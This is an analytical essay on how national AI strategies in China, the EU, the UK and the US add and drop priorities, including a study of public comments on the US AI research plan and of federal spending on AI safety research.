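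China's 2017 plan had six main tasks, one of which was to integrate military and civilian AI. None of the six areas in the 2025 directive is military. This omission is only weak evidence that the priority was dropped, because the 2017 plan still has years to run. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats the new directive as a continuation of the 2017 roadmap, and the State Council could well have left out military matters because the directive concerns the civilian economy.

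AI safety is hard to trace from one Chinese plan to the next, partly because of language. A translator's note in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* explains that the Chinese word 安全 means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security. The last of the eight supports in the AI Plus directive uses this word, so a reader of an English translation may see a safety priority where Chinese officials mean mainly security, or the reverse. China has also done much of its work on the subject through other documents. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) lists laws on data and cybersecurity, ethical norms from 2021, and rules for generative AI services from 2023.

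The European Commission and EU member states adopted a Coordinated Plan on AI in 2018 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version had four objectives: good conditions for developing AI, excellence from the laboratory to the market, AI that works for people, and leadership in high-impact sectors. In April 2025, the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which has five areas: computing, data, adoption in strategic sectors, skills, and simpler regulation. In the 2021 plan, computing and data were part of the first objective, and skills were part of the third.

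The 2021 objective of AI that works for people has no direct successor among the five areas. It included a legal framework to make AI trustworthy, which had become law by 2025 as the AI Act. The Commission then had less need to name trust as a goal, and its plan shifted to helping companies comply. For advocates of safety rules, this is arguably the best reason to lose a heading, since a law is harder to ignore. It does much less for safety research, because the AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and models and does not set aside a share of the EU's research budget for making them safer.

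### Whether anyone closed the old commitments

A government can leave an old commitment open without anyone noticing if nobody keeps a record of it. For the first two EU plans, the European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU's external auditor, examined whether the Commission had implemented the Coordinated Plan effectively. According to *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts* (Pingen, 2024), the audit covered coordination and regulation from 2018 to 2023, measures to spread AI, and EU-funded research.

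They found that the Commission had not coordinated its measures well with those of the member states and had not monitored investment systematically, as the European Court of Auditors put it in a summary. One of the plan's simplest commitments had a clear deadline. Member states were to publish national strategies by June 2019. According to the Portuguese news site Notícias ao Minuto, ten did so in time, five were late, and four still had no strategy at the end of 2023. (These figures account for only 19 of the EU's members.)

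Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the Commission lacked an accurate overview of the AI projects it funded, had too few performance indicators, and did not check projects after they ended. It also spent €600 million less on AI than planned, because the EU's main research programme started late in 2021. Without an accurate overview of its projects, the Commission could hardly know which of its priorities were funded and which had stopped.

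The European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission reassess its investment targets by 2025, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *The European Union must set national AI investment targets*. A Commission spokesperson responded by pointing to the AI Act, which the audit had not covered. In the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), ministers agreed that AI research needs measurable targets and indicators, but added that these should not create extra work for the people who run or receive the grants. Without more reporting, the missing information will be difficult to collect.

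The UK government publicly tracks its current AI plan but does not seem to track the 2021 strategy that came before it. In 2022 the government published an AI Action Plan that reported progress on the 2021 strategy, and promised to update it every year, according to the AI Standards Hub. The promise seems to have lapsed after the change of government. Labour ministers instead set up a public dashboard for the 50 actions in their own plan, and said in January 2026 that they had met 38. The dashboard leaves out the 39 actions from 2021, including the one on catastrophic risks, so readers cannot use it to find out whether officials completed, abandoned or forgot them.

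Once officials have published a promised review, they can take it off the list without admitting that anything failed. A heading like "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems" can never be finished, so items should be far easier to drop from a plan made of dated actions than from the US plan. The figure of 38 out of 50 still needs some caution, because the ministers who made the promises also judged whether they had kept them.

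### Comparing strategies in bulk

Five governments are a small sample, and they were chosen because they had versions to compare. The largest recent study is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They searched for an AI strategy in each of 205 countries and found one in 95. They excluded documents that were not public or not in English and counted updated versions as separate strategies, which left 74 national strategies and three regional ones.

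They read every strategy twice. On the first reading, they built a list of codes for the goals, approaches and principles they found, such as "Support National AI Research". On the second, they marked each code as present or absent and copied the passage that justified the mark. They then added up the codes for each year of publication.

| Element | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
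| **Support for national AI research** | 71 |
| **Ethical use of AI** | 68 |
| **Building national capacity** | 61 |
| **Becoming an AI leader** | 59 |
| **Human rights as a goal** | 23 |
| **National security as a goal** | 15 |

Faveri and Bhasin describe the first two as baseline expectations for any credible strategy. Lists may therefore also grow because a government that writes its first strategy late can copy the full set of headings from earlier ones, and would look odd leaving out a subject that nearly every other country includes. The African Union may be an example. Its members' strategies matched the regional strategy more closely than those in the EU or the Nordic-Baltic region did, and Faveri and Bhasin suspect that governments with few AI policy staff drew heavily on the regional text.

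They also warn, following the policy scholar Michael Howlett, that each update may add new elements without dropping old ones, until parts of a strategy contradict each other. They describe second-generation strategies as giving more weight to computing, data, safety frameworks and talent, alongside the earlier priorities of innovation and growth. This fits accumulation, but the study did not measure whether countries dropped old elements. It grouped strategies by year, so a code may become rarer because different countries published that year.

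The yearly totals can also mislead because the number of strategies changes from year to year. Suppose 12 of the 18 strategies from 2019 mention a principle, and all six from 2023 do. The total falls by half even though the share rises from two thirds to 100%. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge the problem but decided against percentages because some years have as few as three strategies. A researcher could still use their data to measure removal by pairing each updated strategy with its original and counting the codes that appear only in the original.

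The study also cannot show how the priority given to safety has changed. Its codes include reliability and explainability but not safety frameworks, which Faveri and Bhasin recommend adding in future studies. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) partly fills this gap for Africa by comparing national strategies on their tone, their attention to safety and how detailed their arrangements are. Attention to safety was uneven and mostly concerned near-term risks, and governments generally presented AI first as an opportunity for development. The safety rating also includes ethics and governance, so it probably overstates attention to safety in the narrower sense.

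Other researchers used software to find the themes. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) reviews an early study that grouped 12 national strategies with a topic model, which sorts words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) used a similar tool to map the main concepts in leading countries' strategies and found that data overlapped with all the other main themes. These methods measure how much space a subject takes up, which a yes-or-no code cannot do. But a program that counts words will treat a promise to fund safety research much the same as a sentence praising safe AI. The 12 early strategies also come from a period when governments wrote mostly about leadership and innovation.

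All these methods share a more basic limit. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and notes that they reveal little about whether governments carried out their strategies or whether the parts worked together. The results also depend on whether one counts headings or actions. The UK kept three headings while its actions rose from 39 to 50, so a reader could argue either that its list was stable or that it grew.

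*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries' safety research on what exists. Its six criteria include a national research institution or programme, dedicated government funding, an official method for assessing risk, and participation in international research or joint testing. These are a much better guide than strategy texts to whether a priority is real. The UK would lose nothing for demoting governance in its 2025 plan, because its institute, funding and joint testing all continue. But the criteria cover only whether something exists, so a government that halved its safety funding would still meet the funding criterion.

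## What public comments ask governments to add or remove

Officials drafted nearly all the strategies compared so far, and they seldom argue against headings that cover their own work. People outside government could be less protective. In 2018, 2022 and 2025, the US government published a Request for Information (RFI) on how its AI research plan should change. Anyone who wanted a strategy dropped could easily say so by email.

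### What the three notices asked

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) sought suggestions for "the addition, removal, or modification of strategic aims". It listed the seven existing strategies, proposed no new subjects, and left open whether the plan needed revising.

In its 2022 notice, the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked how the plan should be "revised and improved". The longer text, circulated by the American Economic Association (2022), repeats the 2018 phrase about removal but adds subjects that officials hoped to hear about, including equity, climate change, healthcare, bias, privacy and international cooperation. It also quotes the seven jobs that the plan must cover by law. The committee could not have agreed to remove any of these, such as education.

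Before the 2022 deadline, officials also held two four-hour online sessions, giving each speaker three minutes. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, advertised them in *Listening Sessions on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2022) to groups "too often left out of the conversation".

The third notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked how the previous administration's plan could be "rewritten", with particular attention to research that industry is unlikely to fund. But it did not invite commenters to name aims to remove. It listed 12 examples of areas the government could prioritize, from new computing hardware to AI for cybersecurity, and added that many others could be relevant. Security, reliability and robustness are among the examples, but the words "safety"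 and "ethics" do not appear in the notice.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to reply** | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Invitation to suggest removals** | Yes | Yes | No, but the plan could be "rewritten" |
| **Subjects suggested** | Only the seven existing strategies | Equity, climate, health, bias, international cooperation and others | 12 examples of research areas |
| **Written responses** | 46 on the official list | Over 60 | 333 |
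| **New strategy that followed** | Public-private partnerships | International collaboration | No new edition so far |

The 2025 total excludes submissions that NITRD judged to be duplicates or off topic. A separate request, on the AI Action Plan, drew more than 10,000 responses, according to FedScoop, and officials said they would consider those for the research plan too. But that request, NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025), asked about policy actions to sustain American dominance and avoid burdensome requirements on companies. Few respondents were answering a question about which research to fund, so their comments are a poor guide to what the research plan should keep or drop.

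### Who replied in 2018

NITRD lists 46 responses from the first round. About a quarter came from companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, which appears twice. Five came from medical and health technology organizations and five from universities, although a single doctoral student wrote Princeton's. Only four people are listed without an institution.

*Trends in Responses to the RFI* (EPIC, 2020) contains notes on 42 of the 46 replies. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained this review from the National Security Commission on AI through a freedom of information request. The review lists nine prominent themes, starting with public-private collaboration and including data bias, workforce needs, ethics and the removal of government impediments. The notes do not record anyone asking to drop a strategy, which supports the National Science and Technology Council's account of the replies, but they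 are brief and may have missed a passing remark.

Many respondents accepted the list of seven strategies and worked through it. The notes on the American Medical Association repeat six of the strategies almost word for word, and those on the National Center for Atmospheric Research repeat all seven. Respondents who comment constructively on each heading in turn are in effect supporting keeping those headings.

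A few commenters came closer to asking the government to choose between priorities. Anduril, a defence technology company, wanted it to "make big bets instead of spreading funds across many small investments". Hewlett Packard Enterprise thought AI research should shift from social media to work with societal benefits. According to the reviewer, neither company named a strategy that should lose money to pay for these changes.

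### Twelve responses, sorted by request

Twelve responses, seven from 2018, three from 2022 and two from 2025, give a closer view. Each can ask the government to do one or more of four things:

- **Add:** start a new strategy, research area or programme, or expand one.
- **Keep:** endorse the existing strategies, or continue something the government already funds.
- **Refocus:** change the emphasis among or within strategies that stay.
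- **Remove:** delete a strategy or research topic.

The twelve responses are not a random sample. Nearly all came from organizations with staff whose job is writing policy submissions, and the two from 2025 cannot represent all 333 submitted that year.

The simplest request for an addition came from the Princeton student, Loehr (2018), who proposed an eighth strategy, "Ensure that AI are capable of explaining their decisions". Loehr illustrated the need with a well-known story, which he or she admitted may be apocryphal, about a military image classifier that seemed to spot tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Loehr wrote that no existing strategy addressed the problem directly, yet the 2016 plan already had a topic on explainability under its safety strategy. Topics are easy to miss under headings broad enough to survive, so people ask for new headings to cover them.

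The Niskanen Center (2018), a think tank, called the seven strategies "largely commendable" and asked for an eighth, on legal and regulatory barriers to AI. Amazon Web Services (2018) wanted a clearer vision for investment in the tools AI research depends on, and described commercial cloud computing, which it sells, as essential. The Information Technology Industry Council (2018), a trade association, asked for more research funding, more data sharing and regular meetings between government and industry.

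The *Joint Society Response* (2018), from four computing societies (AAAI, ACM, CRA and SIAM), was the mildest of the twelve comments. It supported the revision and called for continued federal funding of fundamental research. It also endorsed a longer submission, summarized in the Computing Research Association's *CCC Response to NITRD* (2018), which said that AI demanded a concerted effort to set research priorities and that leading researchers were already preparing a roadmap. Researchers were therefore willing to set priorities if they could choose them themselves.

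MITRE (2018), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, thought all seven strategies still needed attention, and suggested further research on the social effects of AI and on adapting roads and other infrastructure so that AI systems can use them. But it argued that the plan was weaker because it declined to define research agendas for agencies. It made the most ambitious proposal in the comments, which was to rewrite each strategy as an outcome that the government intended to achieve, with a lead agency, regular progress reports and White House scrutiny of agencies' budget requests. These changes would not have required adding a strategy to the plan. The 2019 edition again left agencies to set their own agendas.

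The Center for Data Innovation (2018), another think tank, came closest to asking for a removal. The 2016 plan made transparency by design a research goal, but the centre argued that transparency is useful only in limited circumstances, since examining an advanced system's code may not explain its decisions. It wanted the plan to fund research on algorithmic accountability instead, meaning controls that let a system's operator check that it works as intended and correct any harm. This would replace one objective with another under the same heading.

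The centre also noted that in 2017 NSF could not afford to fund $174 million worth of AI proposals it had rated competitive or better. The centre used this shortage to argue that Congress should spend more, though the same shortage could be an argument for deciding what matters least.

In 2022 the Association for Computing Machinery was the clearest advocate for safety and ethics. Matthews (2022), in *Comments in Response to RFI*, wrote on its behalf that it supported all eight strategies but would "especially encourage a focus on strategies 3 and 4". The association did not say which of the other six should get less attention, so its request for reprioritization was incomplete.

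*Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* (Nabil, 2022) cited the Center for Data Innovation's 2018 response in arguing that transparency should not take priority over accuracy, except in fields such as criminal justice. It also asked the government to track the results of its AI grants by subfield, so that policymakers could move money to the more promising ones. The 2023 edition of the plan has only one page on evaluating how agencies carry it out.

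The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) headed its first answer with the notice's question about the "addition, removal, or modifications of strategic aims." There it praised American values and asked for investment in education and hardware and for support for existing law, but it proposed no removals.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, took the opposite side from the Association for Computing Machinery in its 2025 *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence*. ITIF thought the plan had focused too much on preventing harm, and warned that "making AI safer does not guarantee it will be usable, scalable, or adopted". But it called the plan's range of topics appropriate and wanted all nine strategies re-examined so that they served the goal of "unlocking" AI, a kind of change Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

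The Business Roundtable, which represents more than 200 chief executives, asked the government in the same year to maintain the AI Safety Institute and to maintain and expand the National AI Research Resource.

| Response | Add | Keep | Refocus | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, 2018 | Yes | | | |
| Information Technology Industry Council, 2018 | Yes | | | |
| Loehr, 2018 | Yes | | | |
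| AAAI, ACM, CRA and SIAM, 2018 | | Yes | | |
| MITRE, 2018 | Yes | Yes | | |
| Niskanen Center, 2018 | Yes | Yes | | |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Matthews, 2022 | | Yes | Yes | |
| Nabil, 2022 | Yes | | Yes | |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2022 | Yes | Yes | | |
| ITIF, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Business Roundtable, 2025 | Yes | Yes | | |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **4** | **0** |

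Another reader might move one or two responses between the first two columns, since asking to "continue" something often means asking for more of it. The last column is less open to interpretation. The third makes the wish to refocus look more widespread than it was. Three of its four responses came from one line of argument, because the Center for Data Innovation is affiliated with ITIF and Nabil borrowed from the centre.

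### The removals that respondents did want

The same respondents did suggest removals when the subject was rules, and the notes on the 2018 responses contain at least three examples. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence complained that government purchasing rules, especially the Pentagon's, discouraged the development of advanced technology. The University of Texas at Austin wanted to remove impediments to research on the fairness, security and privacy of AI systems. The Niskanen Center wanted a review of the Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of federal rules.

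In *The Secret Sauce Missing from the National AI Strategy*, Hagemann (2018) explained that the Niskanen Center wanted a new strategic goal to "review and identify" rules and policies that may hinder AI. If the council had agreed, the plan would have gained another strategy, even though the aim was to remove rules and policies set out in other documents.

Respondents also tended to ask for more of what they could supply. The American Psychological Association wanted psychologists involved in reducing bias, and ISACA, an association whose members include auditors, wanted a focus on auditing AI. These requests may well have had merit, and experts see the gaps in their own field, but respondents had no similar reason to study someone else's field and report that it deserved less.

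### Experiments on overlooking subtraction

Psychologists have found that people can fail to think of removing something even when doing so would clearly help them. This tendency, called subtraction neglect, could explain the empty column even if commenters weren't acting out of self-interest. The main evidence is a 2021 paper in *Nature* by Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse, Andrew Hales and Leidy Klotz.

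In their best-known experiment, 197 people received a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single small block at one corner. They could earn a dollar by making it stable enough to hold a heavy brick above a toy figure, but each piece they added cost ten cents. The best solution was to remove the small block, which was free and let the roof sit flat on the layer below. In the group that received only these instructions, 41 percent removed a block. In a second group, whose instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free, 61 percent did. Since removal was free in both groups, the reminder apparently brought to mind an option that some people would otherwise not have considered.

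Other tasks gave similar results. When Adams and colleagues asked 91 people to make a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical by adding or removing squares, only 18 removed any. In related experiments, people found the better, subtractive answer more often after several attempts and less often when a second task distracted them. Both findings suggest that adding comes to mind first and subtracting takes further thought. People asked to improve a miniature golf hole were also more likely to suggest removing something if a reminder mentioned both adding and taking away. The government's wording in 2018 and 2022 was close to that reminder.

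The evidence closest to a public consultation comes from archived replies to a new university president who had asked for ideas for improving the institution. Of the 651 replies that researchers classified, only 11 percent proposed removing an existing rule, practice or programme. The archive can't show whether the people who wrote the other 89 percent overlooked subtraction or considered it and preferred to add, and the laboratory tasks can't show how often overlooking it matters outside the laboratory.

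Later work supports the general tendency but suggests it is less uniform. Joshua Juvrud, Laurence Myers and Pär Nyström reported in 2024 that how far people overlook subtraction depends on their age, their culture and the task. Bodo Winter and colleagues found in 2023 that English words for adding and increasing are more common than words for subtracting and decreasing, so the habit may be partly linguistic. Lydia Uhler and colleagues found in 2025 that people leaned toward adding but did so less when subtraction was more efficient, an adjustment the AI model GPT-4 did not make.

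People remove more when they can see that doing so benefits them. In the Lego task, participants paid for every piece they added, whereas people who comment on a national research plan pay nothing to suggest a new heading.

### Whether neglect explains the empty column

As a rough comparison, if each of the 42 respondents in the 2018 notes had had an 11 percent chance of proposing that a strategy be dropped, the rate in the university archive, the probability that none would do so is 0.89⁴², or about 0.7 percent. The archive's rate is per idea, and most respondents sent several ideas, so the probability would be even lower. People who commented on the AI plan were therefore much more reluctant to drop a strategy than members of a university were to drop something of their own, even though they were reminded in the notice that they could.

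The comparison is imperfect because the archive counted unwanted rules as well as unwanted programmes. Counted the same way, the three respondents who wanted rules and impediments removed would make up about 7 percent of the 42, close to the archive's 11 percent. So respondents seem to have been about as able as anyone else to think of things to remove. They proposed removing rules that got in their way but not research priorities, which fits self-interest better than a failure to consider removal.

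The Chamber of Commerce also suggested no removals, even though its staff copied out the word "removal" and so must have noticed the option. This is only one organization, and its staff may have copied the word without thinking about it, but it is hard to imagine a stronger cue to suggest removals.

Suppose a laboratory has room in its response for one more request. It could ask for a new $10 million programme, which would bring it $1 million because ten groups work on the subject. Or it could ask the government to end a different $10 million programme, which would free the money for 200 laboratories to share, at $50,000 each. If both requests are equally likely to succeed, asking for the new programme is worth 20 times as much to the laboratory. It also avoids antagonizing colleagues who may review the laboratory's next grant application.

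Researchers do speak up when a removal threatens them. The file that NITRD posted with the computing societies' 2018 statement also contains part of a 2013 letter from organizations in the field to two senators. The Obama administration had proposed moving a fellowship programme for computational scientists from the Energy Department to NSF, as part of a plan to consolidate education programmes. The organizations accepted the general need to reduce fragmentation but objected to this transfer, even though the programme was not closing.

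Some respondents may have thought that all the strategies were good. The headings are so broad that few people who care about AI would oppose them, since they cover things like shared data sets and a skilled workforce. The comments can't rule out this explanation, which requires neither bias nor self-interest. It suggests that asking people about headings is the wrong way to find out what they would give up.

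### How much officials listen

A strategy might have stayed in the plan even if many commenters had asked to remove it, because officials do not have to act on replies to an RFI. Political scientists have mostly studied comments on proposed binding regulations, which the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider. If an agency ignores an important objection, a court can strike the rule down. Comments on a research plan do not have this legal protection, so they probably have less influence.

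In that stronger setting, the results are mixed. Marissa Golden's 1998 study of 11 rules found that agencies rarely made large changes, that they were more likely to make changes when commenters agreed with one another, and that business did not generally dominate. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's 2006 study of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments found that agencies appeared to alter rules to suit business commenters but not other organized groups. Steven Balla and colleagues found that the Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to mass campaigns of near-identical comments than to other submissions. The number of comments seems to matter less than who sends them and how detailed they are.

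The strategy added in 2019 is consistent with Yackee and Yackee's finding. Public-private collaboration was first on the reviewer's list of themes, companies and trade associations had asked for it, and it became Strategy 8. But the administration already favoured partnerships, so the comments may only have given officials a reason to do what they intended. The proposed strategies on regulatory barriers and on explaining AI decisions were not adopted.

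The 2022 notice asking for comments was a better guide to the outcome than the replies were. The National Science and Technology Council reported that most responses touched on Strategy 3 (ethics) or Strategy 4 (safety and security), and took this as a sign of "heightened priority" for safe, transparent and equitable AI. But the new heading was about international collaboration, one of the subjects officials had asked about. Ethics and safety already had headings, so it made some sense not to create more. Officials could have expanded the existing sections instead, but safety's share of the text halved.

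The council's count also shows little about what those respondents wanted. Those who "referred to" safety might have asked for more research on it, praised it in passing or, like ITIF three years later, complained that it took up too much of the plan. The count doesn't separate these cases or show what respondents would have cut to pay for more safety research.

Officials are just as free to ignore business. The Business Roundtable supported keeping the AI Safety Institute in the comment period that closed on May 29, 2025. The next month, the Commerce Secretary restructured the institute and removed "safety" from its name.

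Removals did not depend on requests either. In 2018, Amazon asked for work on human-like reasoning, and Indiana University asked officials to clarify whether they meant "human-like" or "human-centric" AI. Officials still dropped the plan's topic on human-like AI in 2023.

### A question that would reveal what people would give up

A notice could get more useful answers by asking each respondent to divide 100 points among the strategies it lists. Suppose it lists three. A company gives them 80, 20 and 0 points, a university 10, 80 and 10, and a professional society 30, 70 and 0. The averages are 40, 57 and 3. In free-form letters, all three respondents might have called the third strategy valuable, and a drafter would have recorded unanimous support for it.

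Respondents would still favour their own fields, and a well-organized industry could send hundreds of identical answers, so officials would have to report the results by type of respondent. But nobody could raise one strategy without lowering another. An organization that wanted more safety research would have to show what it would accept less of, which none of the twelve respondents did.

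## Money and performance under long priority lists

Asking people to divide 100 points among the strategies would show what outsiders would give up for AI safety. Officials already make such trade-offs in the federal budget, because money an agency spends on one programme cannot go to another. But agencies do not keep their accounts by strategy, so the accounts do not show which strategies have gained or lost funding.

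### No amounts by strategy

NITRD has published combined figures for federal AI research since the 2020 budget request, and describes this accounting as aligned with the strategies of the 2019 plan. However, its tables sort the money by agency and by "program component area", NITRD's term for the 12 subjects into which it divides all federal computing research. The tables show that NSF spent $537.7 million on core AI research in 2023, but not how much of that went to Strategy 4, on safety and security.

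NITRD separates core AI research from the AI component of work in other areas, such as robotics and data management. Its examples of core research include machine vision, computational linguistics and how someone might exploit flaws in an AI system's goals. Most safety research is therefore probably counted in the core AI line, along with work that makes systems more capable.

The National Science and Technology Council came closer to linking money with strategies in the *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), which lists the plan's nine strategies as the priorities of its AI working group. An appendix, the *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024), matches programmes to each working group's priorities. In the part on networking, each entry has a name, a one-line description and an agency, but no amount. Some matches are also very loose.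 Under a priority on the security and resilience of wireless networks, agencies listed a health app meant to prevent obesity by helping children sleep longer. If they sorted their AI programmes the same way, listing amounts would reveal little about spending on safety.

The link weakened in May 2026, when the council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) described AI research under six focus areas instead of nine strategies.

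| Strategy in the 2023 plan | Closest focus area in the 2026 budget report |
|---|---|
| **1. Long-term research** | Next-generation AI research |
| **2. Human-AI collaboration** | Human-AI collaboration to raise productivity |
| **3. Ethics, law and society** | None |
| **4. Safety and security** | Security and resilience of AI systems |
| **5. Data and testing environments** | Datasets, testbeds and training resources |
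| **6. Standards and benchmarks** | Standards, benchmarks and evaluation |
| **7. Workforce** | None under AI, but education and workforce is a separate area |
| **8. Partnerships** | Partnerships |
| **9. International collaboration** | Part of partnerships |

The report to Congress on AI research spending no longer covers ethics, although Strategy 3 is still in the plan. The 2024 edition defined AI research as including "ethical, legal, and societal implications" and "safety and security". The 2026 edition drops the first phrase and replaces the second with "security and resilience". That category includes research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, so the definition still covers much of the technical safety agenda. Agencies may still be funding ethics research, but they no longer have a place to report it.

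The breakdown came too late to influence the budget it describes. The president sent Congress the 2026 request on May 2, 2025, and Congress finished the spending bills at the end of January 2026. The council published its supplement a year after the request.

The agencies that wrote the plan also hold little of the money. NIST, whose staff made up more than a third of the 2023 writing team, accounted for about 1 percent of that year's federal AI research spending. NSF, which had one member on the team, accounted for a quarter. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, spent the most, about a third of the total, much of it on managing large data sets. Headcount is a crude measure of influence, but a plan written largely by an agency with 1 percent of the money can do little to direct the rest.

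### AI's share in the 2026 request

The budget tables show that AI as a whole did not gain at the expense of other computing research in the 2026 request. The Trump administration had made AI a priority from the start, and the council described the request as targeted on the priorities of the AI Action Plan. But the request would have cut computing research by a third, from an estimated $11.6 billion in 2025 to $7.8 billion, and AI research also by a third, from $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion.

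| Area | 2025, estimated ($ million) | 2026, requested ($ million) | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All computing research** | 11,631 | 7,832 | 100% | 100% |
| **Core AI** | 2,357 | 1,834 | 20% | 23% |
| **AI work within other areas** | 1,834 | 989 | 16% | 13% |
| **Electronics** | 906 | 1,071 | 8% | 14% |
| **Cyber security and privacy** | 834 | 503 | 7% | 6% |
| **Education and workforce** | 328 | 151 | 3% | 2% |

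(The rows overlap, because AI work within other areas also counts toward those areas.)

The request kept AI's total share at 36 percent but shifted money between kinds of AI research. Core AI's share rose by about three percentage points, and the share for AI work in other fields fell by the same amount. Funding for the AI component of cyber security and privacy research fell by two thirds, from $200 million to $66 million, and funding for the AI component of research on how people interact with computers fell by 62 percent. Both areas cover subjects close to Strategies 2 and 4. Electronics, which includes semiconductors, was the only one of the 12 areas to gain money.

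NSF's core AI funding fell by a quarter, from $549 million to $412 million, but its other computing funding fell much further, so AI's share rose from 28 to 49 percent. Officials could therefore truthfully call AI a much higher priority at NSF, even though AI researchers would receive fewer grants.

The comparison relies on a budget request, so it exaggerates the likely cuts. The council noted that agencies tend to spend more on computing research than they request, because they fund more proposals than they expected. For 2024, its earlier report put AI research at $3.0 billion, based on what Congress had enacted, and its later report put it at $3.9 billion, based on what agencies recorded. Comparing the earlier report's 2024 figure with the later report's 2025 figure gives growth of about 40 percent, whereas the later report alone gives 7 percent.

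Congress also rejected most of the proposed cuts and largely preserved core research funding for 2026, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the mechanical engineers' society ASME. The administration then proposed cuts again for 2027. Congress's habit of protecting existing budgets limited the president's ability to change priorities as well as to cut spending.

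### Two budget memoranda, ten months apart

The last two yearly memoranda on research priorities, which tell agencies what to put in their budget requests, treat safety very differently.

*Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), a memorandum dated September 23, 2025, puts AI first among the technologies agencies should invest in. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office. For AI, the memorandum emphasizes "interpretability, controllability, and steerability," robustness against attack, new architectures, and more efficient methods, among other areas. It also prioritizes better ways to evaluate AI systems. The list matches the three research goals of the Action Plan and covers much of the technical work in Strategy 4, but it omits ethics, the subject of Strategy 3.

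The next memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, came on July 21, 2026. In it, Kratsios and Vought (2026) treated AI almost entirely as a tool for science. They asked agencies to fund AI models for particular scientific fields, data to train them, and automated laboratories in which AI systems propose and run experiments. Nothing in the memorandum concerns AI safety, interpretability or robustness.

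In their memorandum, Kratsios and Vought said they were staying out of AI research itself because private money was already abundant there and they wanted to avoid "crowding subfields" that companies fund. That is a sensible test, and the council has used something like it since 2016. But applied field by field, it could favor safety research. Kratsios and Vought also argue that government should support work whose benefits arrive slowly, spread widely and are hard for a company to capture. Methods that would stop anyone's AI system from causing a disaster fit that description quite well, though companies do pay for safety work that makes their own products more reliable.

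The new memorandum does not forbid agencies to fund interpretability. Such a project might fit under the broad subjects in its section on mathematics and computer science, and a few weeks later the White House added "Interpretability and control" to its list of critical technologies. But the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, which contains that list, leaves budget priorities for 2028 to the July memorandum. An official deciding what to request would find safety research on the technology list but not among the budget priorities.

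The two memoranda also show that the White House can drop research priorities quickly. The 2025 edition has sections on polar research, ocean exploration and chronic disease, and the 2026 edition has none. Kratsios and Vought wrote a new document, as the British and Canadian governments did with their AI strategies, and left these priorities out without announcing that they had ended.

They also came unusually close to reprioritizing in the strict sense. They told agencies to raise the share of foundational research relative to later-stage development, and to favor the biological sciences over the broader life sciences. Both instructions specify what should gain and what should lose, which none of the nine strategies has done. Agencies must report the percentage split between types of research, name the programmes through which they will shift it, and justify any large expansion of later-stage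 work. Agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had 90 days, until October 19, to submit plans for improving how they award grants.

### Five billion dollars from a shrinking total

The day after the memorandum, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science. This was the first large sum for the Genesis Mission, which had begun in November 2025 without a defined budget. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios said at the same hearing that total federal research funding was set to decline in 2027.

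If both happen, AI for science will take a larger share of funding at the expense of other research. This is the clearest recent case of the White House moving research money toward a priority, which it did through a presidential order, a budget memorandum and an announcement. The pledge did little for safety, since the money is for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities that use AI.

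Some of the money may not be new, because agencies that already fund AI in science could count existing programmes toward the total. Congress may also decline to cut the rest of the research budget, as it did for 2026. A priority can lose money even after Congress has provided it. Members of the committee asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and large differences between planned and actual spending, and he said he was not aware of the details.

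### Safety's share of papers and money

The best-known estimate of safety's share of AI research comes from counting papers. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at CSET, used software to classify papers by subject and estimated that about 2 percent of AI research published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. The number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over that period, but the number of other AI papers also grew. In *Science* the same year, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues put the share at 1 to 3 percent and called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

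These figures are several years old and measure output rather than money. They leave out unpublished work inside companies, and they depend on which papers the classifier labels as safety research. The cost of a paper also varies by subject, so 2 percent of papers could account for well over or under 2 percent of spending.

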